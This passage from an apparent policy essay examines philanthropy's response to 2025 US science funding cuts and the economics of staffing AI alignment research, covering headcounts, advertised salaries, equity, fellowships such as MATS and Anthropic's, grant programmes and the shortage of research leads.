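If public money displaces donations, cutting public funding should increase donations. David and Hall knew of only one author, Kealey, who had claimed that charity and industry could largely replace public funding of basic science.

Something similar happened in the arts after Republicans took control of Congress in the 1994 election and cut the budget of the National Endowment for the Arts (NEA), a federal agency. Dokko (2007), in *Does the NEA Crowd Out Private Charitable Contributions to the Arts?*, estimated that private donations to arts organisations rose by between 60 cents and a dollar for each dollar lost. But people who give to a theatre can judge its plays for themselves, so they rely less on a government agency's opinion than donors to science do.

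The Trump administration's 2025 cuts offer a test of whether public money displaces philanthropy in science. The administration terminated or froze more than 3,800 grants from the NIH and the National Science Foundation that had about $3 billion left to spend, according to Science News' *See the alarming extent of NIH and NSF funding cuts in 2025*. If donors to science had responded like donors to the arts, they would have given at least $1.8 billion more.

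Physics Today's *Philanthropies selectively mitigate damage from lost federal science funding* (2026) reports that the Simons Foundation committed $45 million for universities in New York state to hire 55 junior faculty, and added nearly $34 million to two other programmes. The Gordon and Betty Moore Foundation set aside $55 million for about 400 postdocs. The Research Corporation for Science Advancement gave $800,000 to 11 scientists whose funding had stopped or been delayed. Together, these sums come to about $135 million, or between 4 and 5 cents for each federal dollar.

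Other foundations helped too, so the true figure is higher. The W. M. Keck Foundation's *WMKF Bridge Funding Initiative* supported 75 pairs of professors and doctoral students in California and raised the foundation's yearly spending on basic research by more than half. But Keck's grants for all purposes came to $76 million in 2025, and even adding all of them brings the total to only about 7 cents per dollar.

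Some of the money may also have replaced other science grants instead of adding to them, since Moore's $55 million came out of a science budget of a little over $210 million. *Philanthropy Can Not Fill Gaps Left By Federal Attacks On NPOs* (The NonProfit Times, 2026) reports a survey of 183 foundations of all kinds, in which only a third had paid out a larger share of their assets than usual.

The foundations' $135 million is larger relative to the cuts if we leave out money that scientists eventually got back. Grant Witness, a group that tracks the cuts, estimates that university researchers have still lost more than $500 million from disrupted NIH grants (Wall Street Journal, 2026). The $135 million is about a quarter of that, though Simons will spend its share over several years and the foundations weren't only helping people who had lost NIH grants.

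Science donors gave roughly $17 billion in 2023, so they would have had to give about a tenth more to replace 60% of the $3 billion. They could probably have managed that, which suggests that federal money had not been holding back a large amount of philanthropy. But the test covers little more than a year. Foundations may have been saving money in case Congress passed the much larger cuts the administration wanted. France Córdova, who heads an association of science funders, wrote in the Stanford Social Innovation Review that the proposed cuts at four agencies totaled $30.5 billion. Donors would have had to nearly triple their giving to replace that, but in January 2026 Congress passed a nearly flat budget. Some funders also feared reprisals, according to WHYY, a Philadelphia broadcaster.

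The cuts also don't refute Payne's finding that federal grants attract donors. Scientists whose grants the administration cancelled for political reasons had won them in competitions judged by other scientists. Donors could still treat those grants as a mark of quality, so they had no reason to give less when the federal money was cut.

The change in where foundations put their money is easier to see than any change in the total. Several moved towards young scientists, and some towards subjects that the administration had singled out, such as climate research. Supporting a postdoc through a bad year may help research out of proportion to the sum spent, because a later public programme would otherwise have to offer higher pay to win that trained person back. But the support is brief, and the University of Washington used $2.5 million from Moore to pay 16 postdocs for 9 to 24 months. Mark Raizen,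 a physicist who relies mostly on foundations, told Physics Today that federal agencies renew grants for good work, whereas foundations lose interest once an idea is proven.

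## Who employs alignment researchers and what they are paid

Companies, governments, non-profits and universities all hire alignment researchers from the same small field. A public count from September 2025 found about 600 people working full time on technical AI safety, which includes alignment research, up from an estimated 300 in 2022.

### What the headcount leaves out

The count covers organisations, not individuals. Its compiler searched the web for groups doing technical safety work, partly with an AI research tool, then looked at each group's website and estimated its full-time staff. The resulting list has 70 organisations, a few of them closed, with 620 current staff.

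This method misses people who work on safety at places that don't call themselves safety organisations, such as a machine learning professor who spends half her time on it. The list also has few Chinese groups. It counted 10 staff at the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley, but a researcher there put the number at about 18. If every entry were too low by the same proportion, the true total would be about 1,100.

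Other errors make the total too high. Apart Research appears twice, once with 10 staff and once with 40, and some of the listed organisations mainly train or house researchers. AI safety is also broader than alignment. About 100 of the 620 worked at three organisations listed in the count as testers of AI models: the UK AI Security Institute, Apollo Research and METR, an American non-profit that measures what AI systems can do on their own.

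The number of safety staff had grown by about 21% a year, and at that rate it would reach around 750 by late 2026. A 2022 forecast was for only 484 by 2025, so either the field grew faster than expected or the second search was more thorough.

University groups had about 130 of the 620 staff, and the AI Security Institute had 50. Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Meta together had only 90. Most of the other 350 or so worked at non-profits and small companies. The figures for the big companies are the least reliable, because a company's website rarely shows how many of its researchers work on safety. The count included 15 people at OpenAI, yet in 2026 the company was recruiting for at least three separate safety teams.

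### Research leads and junior staff

None of these figures separates research leads from the people they supervise, though employers do distinguish them when recruiting. *Research Lead* (2026), a job listing from FAR.AI, a non-profit research institute in Berkeley, describes someone who sets a research agenda and builds and mentors a team, while still writing code and running experiments. The lead can also direct millions of dollars in grants to outside researchers.

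The US government makes a similar distinction. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests AI systems, is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). NIST wants research scientists at its lower grade to have carried out rigorous research from start to finish, and those at the higher grade must also have designed and led it. NIST hired for both grades under a special authority for occupations with a severe shortage of candidates.

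If each lead supervises five to eight people, a field of 620 has roughly 70 to 100 leads. This estimate is a guess, but a much larger number seems unlikely given a list of 70 organisations, many of which had five staff or fewer.

### What employers advertise

Salary listings show what employers are prepared to pay, but not what anyone earns. OpenAI's *Researcher, Misalignment Research* is for a senior researcher with at least four years' experience in AI safety, security or a related field, while its *Researcher, Agent Safety, Training and Evaluations* requires no earlier safety work. Anthropic asks for significant engineering or machine learning experience but only some familiarity with safety research in its *Research Engineer / Scientist, Alignment Science* listing, and has advertised a similar job with a salary in pounds. Google DeepMind's listings include a fairly junior post, *Research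 Engineer, AGI Safety and Alignment, DeepMind*, and a very senior one, *Senior Staff Research Scientist, Gemini Safety Post-Training, DeepMind* (2026).

For government pay, the AI Security Institute's *Research Engineer/Research Scientist* gives the British scale, and NIST's *Apply on USAJobs* gives the range for a CAISI research scientist. The non-profit figures come from METR's *Member of Technical Staff* and FAR.AI's *Research Engineer*.

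University pay is harder to compare. The nearest equivalents are research posts at The Alan Turing Institute (2026), Britain's national institute for AI, and NIST's *Assistant Research Scientist (PREP0003709)*, part of a programme it runs with American universities. None of these posts is specifically for alignment research.

| Employer and post | Date | Yearly salary | Other pay |
|---|---|---|---|
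| OpenAI, misalignment | June 2026 | $295,000–$445,000 | Equity |
| OpenAI, agent safety | September 2026 | $380,000–$500,000 | Equity |
| Anthropic, alignment, San Francisco | March 2026 | $350,000–$500,000 | Equity |
| Anthropic, alignment, UK | January 2026 | £250,000–£270,000 | Equity |
| Google DeepMind, alignment engineer | August 2026 | $174,000–$253,000 | 15% target bonus, equity |
| Google DeepMind, senior staff scientist | June 2026 | $262,000–$365,000 | 25% target bonus, equity |
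| AI Security Institute, all levels | June 2026 | £65,000–£145,000 | Employer pension payments |
| NIST, CAISI research scientist | December 2025 | $120,579–$195,200 | Federal benefits |
| METR, researcher | June 2026 | $286,000–$503,000 | No equity |
| FAR.AI, research engineer | June 2026 | $100,000–$190,000 | No equity |
| The Alan Turing Institute, research associates | August 2026 | £45,505–£58,482 | No equity |
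| NIST, associate in the university programme | October 2025 | $60,000–$120,000 | No equity |

A CAISI scientist at the top of the range would get a 51% raise by moving to the bottom of OpenAI's range for misalignment research. The gap is larger in Britain. The AI Security Institute has a listing for its Model Transparency team, which studies whether tests of AI models can be trusted. The institute expects to hire at level 4, which pays £85,000 to £95,000, but may hire exceptional candidates at level 5, which pays £105,000 to £115,000. Anthropic's British salary is 2.6 to 3.2 times the level 4 salary. The institute also contributes nearly 29% of base salary to a pension, but this is worth only about £12,800 a year at level 4 and closes little of the gap.

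The British government has already stretched its pay rules to offer this much. At level 7, the highest, the base salary is £71,525, and a technical allowance of £73,475 brings the total to £145,000. But the total has not kept up with the market. The institute's listing for a *Research Scientist* in October 2025 also offered £145,000 at level 7. The total was unchanged in June 2026 because the base salary had risen by £2,755 and the allowance had fallen by the same amount.

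METR matches the companies' salaries although it is not one of them. Its *Careers* page describes its base salaries as competitive with top AI laboratories, and its range for researchers is close to Anthropic's. In August 2026, a job-board copy of METR's *Member of Technical Staff, Cyberforensics* listed a salary of $402,048 to $578,583 for investigating incidents involving AI systems, more than any company salary in the table.

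The market-wide pay effect also applies to METR, which doesn't sell AI, so donors who want its work done have to pay something like what AI companies pay. The midpoint of METR's salary range for researchers is about $395,000, compared with $145,000 for engineers at FAR.AI. At those midpoints, $4 million covers a year's salary for about ten METR researchers or 27 FAR.AI engineers. The jobs differ, and METR may be getting more experienced people.

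Advertised pay rises with seniority, but less than one might expect given how few research leads there are. Including target bonuses, the midpoint of Google DeepMind's pay range for a senior scientist is about 60% higher than for an alignment engineer. Level 7 at the AI Security Institute pays about twice as much as level 3. METR used to advertise separately for research leads but now uses one listing for all its research jobs, so its wide pay range covers both leads and other researchers. Companies may also pay their best people in ways that a salary range doesn't show.

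### Equity

The main one is equity, meaning shares in the company or rights to buy them. None of the company listings gives its value. According to NCSES, research staff across all US companies received about 22 cents in stock for every dollar of salary and benefits in 2023. But at a fast-growing AI company, equity can be worth more than the salary.

Suppose a researcher earns a salary of $400,000 a year and also gets shares worth $1.6 million, which become hers in equal parts over four years. The shares add $400,000 a year to her pay. If the share price doubles soon after she joins, they add $800,000 a year, and if it halves they add $200,000. A government institute that matched only her salary would be offering between a third and two thirds of her total pay, depending on a share price that nobody could have known when she took the job.

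Equity also makes people expensive to hire away. If she leaves after two years, she usually loses the shares she hasn't yet received. An institute that wants to hire her has to persuade her to give up shares worth $800,000 at their original price and accept any cut in salary.

Some of this money may come back to the field as donations. Anthropic offers to match its employees' donations of equity, and those who care about AI safety may give shares to non-profits that do safety research. Those non-profits can then compete with Anthropic for researchers.

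### Whether record offers raise pay for alignment work

The nine-figure offers that newspapers reported in 2025 were for researchers who build more capable models, not for alignment researchers. Sanders and Schneier (2026), in *Why Sky-High Pay for AI Researchers Is Bad for the Future*, cite Meta's reported offer of $250 million over four years to a co-founder of a start-up that trained AI agents to use computers. That is $62.5 million a year, or 125 times the top of Anthropic's pay range for alignment researchers.

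Such an offer can make financial sense because these companies spend so much. Google, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta together spent $380 billion on AI in 2025, according to Sanders and Schneier, an average of $95 billion each. A researcher who makes $95 billion of spending 0.1% more productive is worth $95 million a year to the company. A safety institute with a budget of $100 million would gain $100,000 from the same improvement.

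The offers could still affect alignment pay, because alignment research and work on making models more capable need many of the same skills. OpenAI's agent safety team wants people with a strong intuition for frontier-model research and doesn't require a background in safety. Such people could also work on making models more capable. In Arrow's model of shortages, rising demand for one kind of engineer raises pay for others who can do similar work.

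An engineer might accept 20% less than her best outside offer to work on alignment. If a company would pay her $500,000 to improve its models, an alignment team could hire her for $400,000. If the company's offer rose to $600,000, the alignment team would have to pay $480,000. Both salaries would rise by 20%, as long as she could actually get the company job. An alignment researcher whom no company would hire to build models can't bargain with such offers, and one who would never do that work has little reason to.

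Advertised salaries fell at OpenAI and rose at Anthropic. In July 2025, OpenAI's *Researcher, Misalignment Research* (2025) offered $380,000 to $460,000 in New York. The San Francisco version, OpenAI's *Researcher, Misalignment Research* (2026), offered $295,000 to $445,000 the following April. A January 2026 copy of Anthropic's *Research Engineer / Scientist, Alignment Science* gives $315,000 to $340,000, and the March version gives $350,000 to $500,000. But Anthropic described the January range as expected base pay and the March one as the range for the role, so part of the increase may just be a change in what it chose to publish.

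The rise in pay is clearer at METR. In 2024 METR offered research scientists $158,000 to $365,000. By June 2026 the bottom of its range for researchers had risen by 81% and the top by 38%. Combining the leads' posts with the others could explain the higher top, but not the large rise at the bottom.

Pay for alignment work has probably gone up, at least at METR, but it's hard to say how much of the increase is due to a few enormous offers, because general demand for people who can work with large AI models would also have raised pay. If companies did give their alignment researchers large raises after 2025, those raises may well have been in equity.

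### Who moves, and why

Researchers move between all four kinds of employer. The AI Security Institute's staff include former employees of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Geoffrey Irving, who advises its Model Transparency team, worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Paul Christiano left OpenAI in 2021 and founded a non-profit, the Alignment Research Center, then joined the US government institute that later became CAISI.

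Some of the best-known moves were between companies. Jan Leike, who co-led OpenAI's team for aligning future AI systems, resigned in May 2024. He wrote on X that his team had struggled to get enough computing power and that safety had come second to products. He joined Anthropic the same month. John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, followed him in August. Schulman said he was leaving to concentrate on alignment and return to hands-on work, not because of a lack of support at OpenAI. He left Anthropic about six months later.

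Neither man mentioned pay, but that isn't strong evidence that it doesn't matter, since people rarely announce that they changed jobs for money. The clearest sign that pay, or something else about companies, attracts researchers is how many academics companies recruit. Sanders and Schneier cite a 2025 paper by Jurowetzki and colleagues based on data from nearly seven million papers. In its model, AI researchers about five years into their careers whose work was among the most cited were 100 times more likely to move to industry within a year than ten-year veterans with average citations.

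The ratio compares two extremes and doesn't show how many people leave. If one in 2,000 of the veterans moves each year, then one in 20 of the young stars does. At that rate, a university would lose about 40% of its best young researchers in a decade, at the age when many would become research leads.

Public employers can offer researchers advantages other than pay. The AI Security Institute gives its researchers early access to unreleased models from several companies, plenty of computing power and freedom from product deadlines. Its staff can compare the step-by-step reasoning of models from competing laboratories, which would be difficult for someone at Anthropic or OpenAI because companies seldom show this reasoning to rivals. METR has begun to place researchers inside frontier laboratories for up to several weeks. They remain independent of the laboratories while they investigate incidents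 and test how well the laboratories monitor their AI agents.

The right to publish attracts researchers less than Stern's work on scientists' pay might suggest. Sanders and Schneier estimate that researchers give up roughly 20% of their pay for it. A 20% cut to the bottom of Anthropic's British range would leave £200,000, which is £55,000 more than the AI Security Institute's top salary. Alignment researchers at Anthropic and OpenAI also publish, so those companies may already be paying them less in return for that right.

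Nationality and visa rules also limit where researchers can work. CAISI's research post is open only to US citizens. The AI Security Institute may hire people of any nationality but strongly prefers those who can get a security clearance. Anthropic sponsors visas but warns that it can't get one for every candidate. Because METR is a non-profit, it expects to be able to offer foreign recruits an H-1B visa outside the annual cap that limits companies. It might therefore add researchers to the American field who couldn't get a visa through a company.

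ExecutiveGov's *NIST's CAISI Seeks Partners to Advance AI Action Plan Priorities* reports that CAISI plans to use guest researchers and collaborations with non-profits as well as ordinary federal recruitment. A guest researcher whose employer keeps paying her can work for the government without resigning or taking a pay cut, but she may be reluctant to criticise the company she will return to.

When alignment researchers change jobs within the field, their number stays the same, but the research can still improve, for instance if someone gets better access to models or more computing power. OpenAI's agent safety job listing could enlarge the field because it invites people from other work to apply.

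### The dispute over very high pay

Sanders and Schneier argue that very high pay for a few people is bad for science. They think such pay rests on a myth of the lone genius, when most important discoveries come from teams. They cite a study of papers from 1900 to 2011, which found that larger collaborations had more impact, and another which found that the teams Nobel laureates publish with have been growing. They also fear that universities will lose researchers who are driven by curiosity and can criticise companies independently.

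They want universities to stay out of the bidding. They say a university should raise the pay of graduate students and postdocs, limit salary growth for star professors, and compete through its mission and the freedom it gives its staff. Their example of a public alternative is Apertus, an open language model that Swiss universities built with the national supercomputing centre. It isn't meant to compete with the most advanced commercial models.

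The evidence on teams doesn't settle how much to pay a team's lead. Large teams tend to have more money and equipment, which could explain some of their success, and a team of thirty may achieve little if nobody on it can choose a good problem. In a field with perhaps 100 leads, a high salary may be a sensible way to keep one.

The main argument for very high pay is that it attracts talented people. Students respond to money, as seen in US engineering and biomedical enrolments, so a few very large offers might persuade able people to study machine learning instead of, say, finance.

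But a tiny chance of a fortune adds little to average lifetime earnings. If one machine learning researcher in 10,000 gets $250 million, that adds an average of $25,000 per researcher. A raise of $5,000 a year would add more than that after six years, and would be much more certain. People may overestimate their chances, as they do with lotteries. The offers would also attract students to jobs that make models more capable, so alignment would benefit only if some of those students later moved into it.

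The danger that Sanders and Schneier describe is more serious for alignment than for most sciences, because outside researchers are supposed to check the companies' work. If the companies employ nearly everyone who understands frontier models, few people will be able to judge their safety claims independently. Higher pay at public institutes and non-profits would help prevent that, which is a reason not to apply Sanders and Schneier's advice on star salaries too strictly. Gibbs's study of US defence laboratories gives some support to their argument about mission. Those laboratories kept good scientists for years without matching the private sector's rewards for skill, although the scientists were not turning down salaries three times as large.

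## What training and grant programmes have added to alignment research

Besides offering higher pay, donors, companies and governments staff alignment research by training newcomers (a supply subsidy) and by giving established researchers grants to work on it (a demand subsidy). Most of this money so far has been private, but it affects pay and researcher numbers in much the same way as public money would.

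### Fellowships for newcomers

The largest training programme is MATS, which pairs junior researchers with mentors from AI companies, non-profits and government. Fellows spend 10 to 12 weeks on a research project, and about three quarters then stay for a funded extension of 6 to 12 months. In winter 2024–25, 878 people applied for about 80 places. The summer 2026 programme had 2,210 applicants for about 120 places, according to MATS's *How has the applicant pool changed across cohorts?* Applicants per place therefore rose from about 11 to about 18.

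Ryan Kidd of MATS says each additional fellow costs $40,800. In summer 2026 a fellow received a $15,000 stipend, $12,000 for computing, housing and meals, so Kidd's figure probably leaves out the cost of extending fellows' projects. Good Ventures' *MATS Research — AI Safety Research Expenses (2025)* lists about $2.3 million for extending the winter 2024–25 projects, or $29,000 for each of 80 fellows. Adding this to Kidd's figure gives a full cost of around $70,000 per fellow.

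By MATS's own count, about 80% of its 446 alumni, or roughly 350 people, work in AI safety or security. The estimated number of technical safety researchers rose by only about 300 between 2022 and 2025. MATS alumni could account for all of that growth, though some work on policy and others would have joined the field anyway.

The 80% may be too high. In a 2024 survey by MATS, 78% of the 72 alumni who replied were doing alignment research, but more than half of the alumni didn't reply. If all of those had left the field, the share would have been 36%. Christopher Clay's outside count, *Where do AI Safety Fellows go?*, makes that unlikely. He looked up 647 participants in nine fellowships, including MATS, and judged that about 80% still worked in AI safety, though he warned that he had worked quickly and without a formal definition. He also found people through LinkedIn, so he may have missed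 some who left the field and don't mention the fellowship there.

Anthropic's fellowship began as a pilot for 10 to 15 people, and more than 200 have taken part since early 2025. Fellows work for four months on questions that Anthropic's researchers propose. They receive $3,850 a week, according to Built In's *This Anthropic Fellowship Offers $3,850 a Week*, and Anthropic spends about $15,000 a month on computing for each of them. That comes to about $127,000 per fellow, excluding mentors' time.

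Anthropic's stipend for trainees would come to $200,000 over a full year, more than the top salary FAR.AI advertises for research engineers. A public programme that wanted the same trainees would have to compete with that. But nearly half of Anthropic's money goes on computing, which adds to the research without raising anyone's pay.

OpenAI's Safety Fellowship also provides a stipend, computing and mentors. The first cohort runs from 14 September 2026 to February 2027, so it has no results yet. The Next Web's *OpenAI launched a safety fellowship* (2026) reports that the company announced the fellowship hours after The New Yorker described how OpenAI had dissolved two of its safety teams. If the fellowship replaces permanent posts, it would add little to the field, though OpenAI was still recruiting for other safety teams in 2026.

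### Grants for established researchers

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) runs the Alignment Project, which gives grants to researchers in any discipline. It received more than 800 applications, shortlisted 101 and funded 60, according to AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*. The fund has £27 million, including £5.6 million from OpenAI, so the average grant is about £450,000. AISI can also provide computing credits.

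This grant programme is a demand subsidy, but it works partly like a supply subsidy because it brings in people from mathematics, economics and cognitive science. For example, Dirk Bergemann of Yale and Stephen Morris of MIT are using the economics of incentives to study how to control AI systems. Professors like these can already lead research and supervise students. The programme received 13 applications per grant, although Myers's study of NIH funding suggests that it takes a lot of money to move established scientists to a new topic. This may be because some applicants were already working on alignment, and because a professor can accept a grant and still spend most of her time on her old subject.

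In February 2026 the British government expected to open a second round of grants that summer, according to *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development* (2026). AISI's *The Alignment Project* now describes a similar programme in 2026 as unlikely, although the institute plans other academic grants. Researchers who changed subject for the first round therefore can't count on a second grant, much like biomedical scientists after the NIH doubling.

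Far more money comes from Coefficient Giving, the philanthropic funder formerly called Open Philanthropy. It committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and training in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, according to its *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026). In August 2026 alone it committed $352 million, and it expects the year's total to exceed $1 billion. A total of $1 billion would be about $1.6 million for each of the 620 people in the September 2025 count, though many grants last several years and some pay for other kinds of work.

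When funding grows this fast, there is a real risk that it raises researchers' pay instead of buying more research. Coefficient Giving's commitments will have risen about sixfold in two years, while the number of safety researchers had been growing by about 21% a year. These figures don't give a value for η, because Coefficient Giving is only one of several funders and much of its money buys computing. But Coefficient Giving encourages its grantees to budget for higher salaries to compete for top talent, and it reports that there are more promising projects than people to work on them.

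Coefficient Giving's largest AI safety grant is $160 million for Resolution, a non-profit founded in June 2026 and led by Geoffrey Irving. According to Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving*, $52 million depends on how well hiring goes and how much computing the work needs. Holding back a third of the money is sensible because an organisation that can't find enough good researchers is then under less pressure to spend the whole grant outbidding others for them. Resolution pays much more than non-profits and universities usually do, but it won't match the equity that frontier laboratories offer.

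Other donors support the same organisations. FAR.AI raised over $30 million in 2025 from Coefficient Giving, Schmidt Sciences, the Survival and Flourishing Fund and others, according to *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026).

| Programme | Kind of subsidy | Applicants and places | Approximate cost | Results so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATS | Supply, with some computing | 2,210 for about 120 (summer 2026) | $70,000 per fellow, including extension | About 80% of alumni in AI safety |
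| Anthropic fellows | Supply, with computing | Over 200 fellows since early 2025 | $127,000 per fellow | Over 35% of past fellows joined Anthropic |
| OpenAI Safety Fellowship | Supply, with computing | First cohort under way | Stipend, computing and mentoring | None before February 2027 |
| Alignment Project | Mostly demand, with computing | Over 800 for 60 grants | £450,000 per project | Projects began in 2026 |
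| Coefficient Giving | Mostly demand, some training | Varies by grant | Over $1 billion expected in 2026 | Several grantees growing fast |

Coefficient Giving's known training grants are much smaller than its grant to Resolution. In 2024, when it was called Open Philanthropy, it recommended $3.4 million for two MATS cohorts, according to Good Ventures' *MATS Research — MATS Program 6.0 + 7.0*. Its 2025 grants included $2.3 million for the ERA fellowships and $1 million for ARENA, a course for alignment engineers. At $70,000 each, $160 million would pay for nearly 2,300 MATS fellows, almost four times the number of people in the September 2025 count of the whole field. But few of these fellows would find a supervisor afterwards.

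### The supervision limit

Late in 2025, MATS interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders about what the field needed. They said it had plenty of talented juniors but too few senior people to guide them. Each senior researcher can supervise only a few juniors before supervision gets worse, so employers hire people who need very little supervision, even when they have money for more staff.

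These are impressions from interviews, not measurements, but other evidence is consistent with them. In the 2024 survey, 29% of MATS alumni were doing alignment research independently, and Clay found that 11% of fellows had gone on to another fellowship. Some may have preferred these routes to a job, but Kidd describes many of the people MATS rejects as very proficient researchers or engineers who can't find a better option.

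If MATS filled three cohorts of 120 fellows a year and 80% of them stayed in the field, it would add 288 people a year. At six juniors per research lead, they would need 48 new leads a year, about half the number the field seems to have now.

The shortage is less obvious during the fellowships. For the winter 2024–25 cohort, 87 would-be mentors applied to MATS and together asked for 223 fellows, when MATS expected to take only 80. Some of these mentors may not have been good enough. But many research leads can probably spare a few hours a week for three months even if they can't manage another employee for years, so the shortage matters most when fellows look for permanent jobs. Some large employers also told MATS that internal headcount rules had stopped them from hiring when they had the capacity to grow.

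Employers are also cautious because a bad hire uses up a lead's time. They trust references from researchers they know more than they trust publications or interviews. Some find that even a three-month fellowship is too short to show whether someone can work independently. MATS (2026) found that information from applications explained only 8% to 34% of the variation in mentors' later ratings of its fellows, depending on the cohort. A coding test helped predict who would be admitted, but not how well they would do.

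About 600 people reached the last stage of the summer 2026 selection, and MATS made offers to about 120. If applications predict performance so poorly, many of the other 480 might have done just as well. This inference is uncertain because the ratings cover only people MATS admitted, and any selection test looks weaker when everyone compared has already passed it. Still, the evidence suggests that MATS could expand without a large fall in quality if it had enough mentors.

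### Ways to get more supervision

Mentors could each take more fellows. Daniel Filan reports in *MATS mentor selection* that the median fellow in one MATS cohort shared a mentor with only one other fellow. MATS also gives every fellow a research manager, which should leave mentors more time for scientific questions. Employers could use similar managers, but somebody still has to judge whether a research direction is promising, and MATS's interviewees thought this skill was the hardest to teach.

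Funders can also recruit leads from nearby fields. Coefficient Giving gave an initial $10 million to Jacob Tsimerman, a Fields Medal-winning mathematician, for an institute that will encourage top mathematicians to work on AI safety. Such recruits know how to supervise students but may not know which alignment problems matter. AISI therefore lends experts to its grantees, and in *The Alignment Project Application Guidance* it promised every shortlisted applicant a research sponsor for four weeks. If sponsors spent one day a week on each of 101 applicants, this would take nearly two years of one expert's working time. Recruiting leads from other fields therefore takes some of existing alignment researchers' time.

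New organisations turn promising researchers into leads faster, because founders have to choose a direction and hire people. About 10% of MATS alumni have founded an organisation or a team. One such organisation is Apollo Research, which tests AI models for scheming. Its head thinks it almost certainly wouldn't exist without MATS. Apollo has grown from eight staff in May 2023 to about 40, according to Manifund's *Regranting in 2026* (2026).

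Manifund gives individual researchers a budget to pass on as small grants. In 2023, one such grant of $143,000 provided the first funding for Timaeus, an alignment group that later merged with Resolution. Manifund calculates that its stake has since grown 53-fold, but it bases this on how much money another donor gave later. The figure would be the same if that money went on higher salaries rather than more research.

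Coefficient Giving's Project Tailwind looks for people to found new safety organisations, and the funder thinks many staff at frontier laboratories would have more impact by doing so. A research lead who leaves a company to found one doesn't immediately increase the number of leads, but she may be able to supervise more people there, especially if the company wouldn't let her team grow.

Training can also focus on leads. MATS has started a residency for up to 30 people a year, which Kidd described as a one- to two-year programme for senior researchers. If half of them became leads and wouldn't have done so otherwise, the field would gain up to 15 leads a year. That would be a large increase, but still far fewer than the 48 needed to supervise every new MATS fellow who stayed.

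AI tools could reduce the need for juniors. MATS's interviewees reported that experienced engineers use coding agents much better than beginners, who often accept badly designed code. Employers expected to need fewer people for junior technical work within two to five years, and more people who could choose good problems and check an AI system's work. A programme that trains people only to run experiments might therefore produce graduates just as demand for them falls.

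### Fellows who join frontier laboratories

Over 35% of Anthropic's past fellows, perhaps 60 to 70 people, have joined the company full time to work on safety. That is a large number compared with the 90 or so safety staff in the September 2025 count of the four big companies.

Probably between 5% and 45% of fellows from the nine fellowships in Clay's data worked at frontier laboratories. Clay estimated that 4.5% worked there outside the safety teams. About 80% of all fellows were still in AI safety, mostly at non-profits, which leaves less than 40% for safety work at companies, universities and governments combined. The share at frontier laboratories should therefore be well below 45%. It is probably higher for technical fellowships like MATS than for the policy and journalism programmes that Clay also included.

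Anthropic loses nothing when fellows join the company, because the fellowship lets it see how people work before it offers them a job. MATS also counts a job at an existing organisation as a success, and many of its mentors come from the laboratories. A government that only wants more alignment research might also count such a hire as a success. It would pay about $70,000 once, and the company would then pay the researcher's salary of several hundred thousand dollars a year. Each trained person a company hires may also make it less eager to recruit from public institutes.

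Without public fellowships, companies might have paid for the training themselves. Anthropic already spends about $127,000 on each of its own fellows, so a public fellowship could displace company money. A government that wants independent experts to check companies' safety claims also loses potential reviewers when fellows join those companies. If 35% of fellows did so, a programme costing $70,000 per fellow would spend about $108,000 for each one who went elsewhere.

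Donors who worry about powerful AI are also concerned that alignment training might supply people who make models more capable. In MATS's 2024 survey, only one respondent (1.4%) reported doing such work. Clay's figure is higher, at 4.5%, but it covers people outside safety teams, who don't necessarily work on capabilities.

### Who would have entered the field anyway

Clay's data can't show how many fellows would have entered the field without a fellowship, and several people who run these programmes told him they would like to know. MATS asked its summer 2023 fellows what they might have done otherwise, allowing more than one answer. Half said they might have done independent research, 46% said they might have studied on their own, and 41% said they might have worked at a technology company.

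If 41% of the fellows were new to the field and 80% of those stayed, the cost of each additional researcher rises from $70,000 to about $213,000. This could still be good value for someone who stays for a decade. The other fellows may have benefited too, since Kidd thinks the usual alternative is to get a small grant, move to a research hub and hope to find a mentor.

In MATS's 2025 alumni survey, 32 people said the programme had helped by improving their research or technical skills, 30 by strengthening their CV, 24 through professional connections and 21 through a reference from their mentor. Better skills add to the field's research. But if limited supervision fixes the number of junior posts, a better CV or reference mostly helps one candidate get a job that another would have taken. Comparing alumni with rejected applicants would then overstate what the fellowship adds, just as comparing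 firms can overstate what a grant adds.

The quality of the work is also hard to judge. More than 65% of Anthropic's fellows have published research from their fellowship, and one fellow developed a method for blocking new ways of tricking the company's models, which Anthropic used as a key part of its safeguards. MATS fellows have co-written more than 150 papers, with over 7,400 citations. But some fellows would have written good papers elsewhere, and citations measure how much attention research gets, not whether it makes AI systems safer. Mentors gave MATS fellows average ratings of 7.2 to 7.5 out of 10 across four cohorts, but they had chosen those fellows themselves.

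Romer's proposal to offer science fellowships at random among qualified applicants would also work for alignment training programmes. MATS could rank its 600 finalists as usual, admit the strongest, and draw lots among the next 100 for the last 40 places. Two years later, it could compare what share of those who won and lost the draw were doing alignment research, and ask independent researchers to assess their work without knowing who had won a place. With groups this small, only a large difference would be detectable, but MATS now runs three cohorts a year and could combine their results.

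## What a large public alignment programme would buy

Three MATS cohorts of 120 fellows cost roughly $25 million a year. Some people argue that governments should spend more than a hundred times as much on alignment, but few of them discuss who would do the work.

### What people have proposed

*When AI Policy is Handcuffed, Spend on Alignment* (Fox, 2025) proposes a Global Alignment Fund, to which 11 countries with AI safety institutes would each give 1% of their government's research budget. Fox expects the fund to raise the world's alignment spending almost tenfold from at most $400 million a year, which implies about $3.5 billion of new money annually. His starting figure is out of date, because Coefficient Giving alone expects to commit more than $1 billion in 2026. The same fund would now raise spending perhaps fourfold.

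Samuel Hammond's *A Manhattan Project for AI Safety* (Foundation for American Innovation, 2023) suggests spending "several billion dollars", much of it on secure government data centres and on training models too large for companies to run profitably, to learn how they fail before anyone sells them. That is much less than the original Manhattan Project, which by Hammond's figures cost $24 billion in today's money. Lawfare puts the Manhattan and Apollo programmes at about 0.4% of US GDP a year, which would be about $100 billion now.

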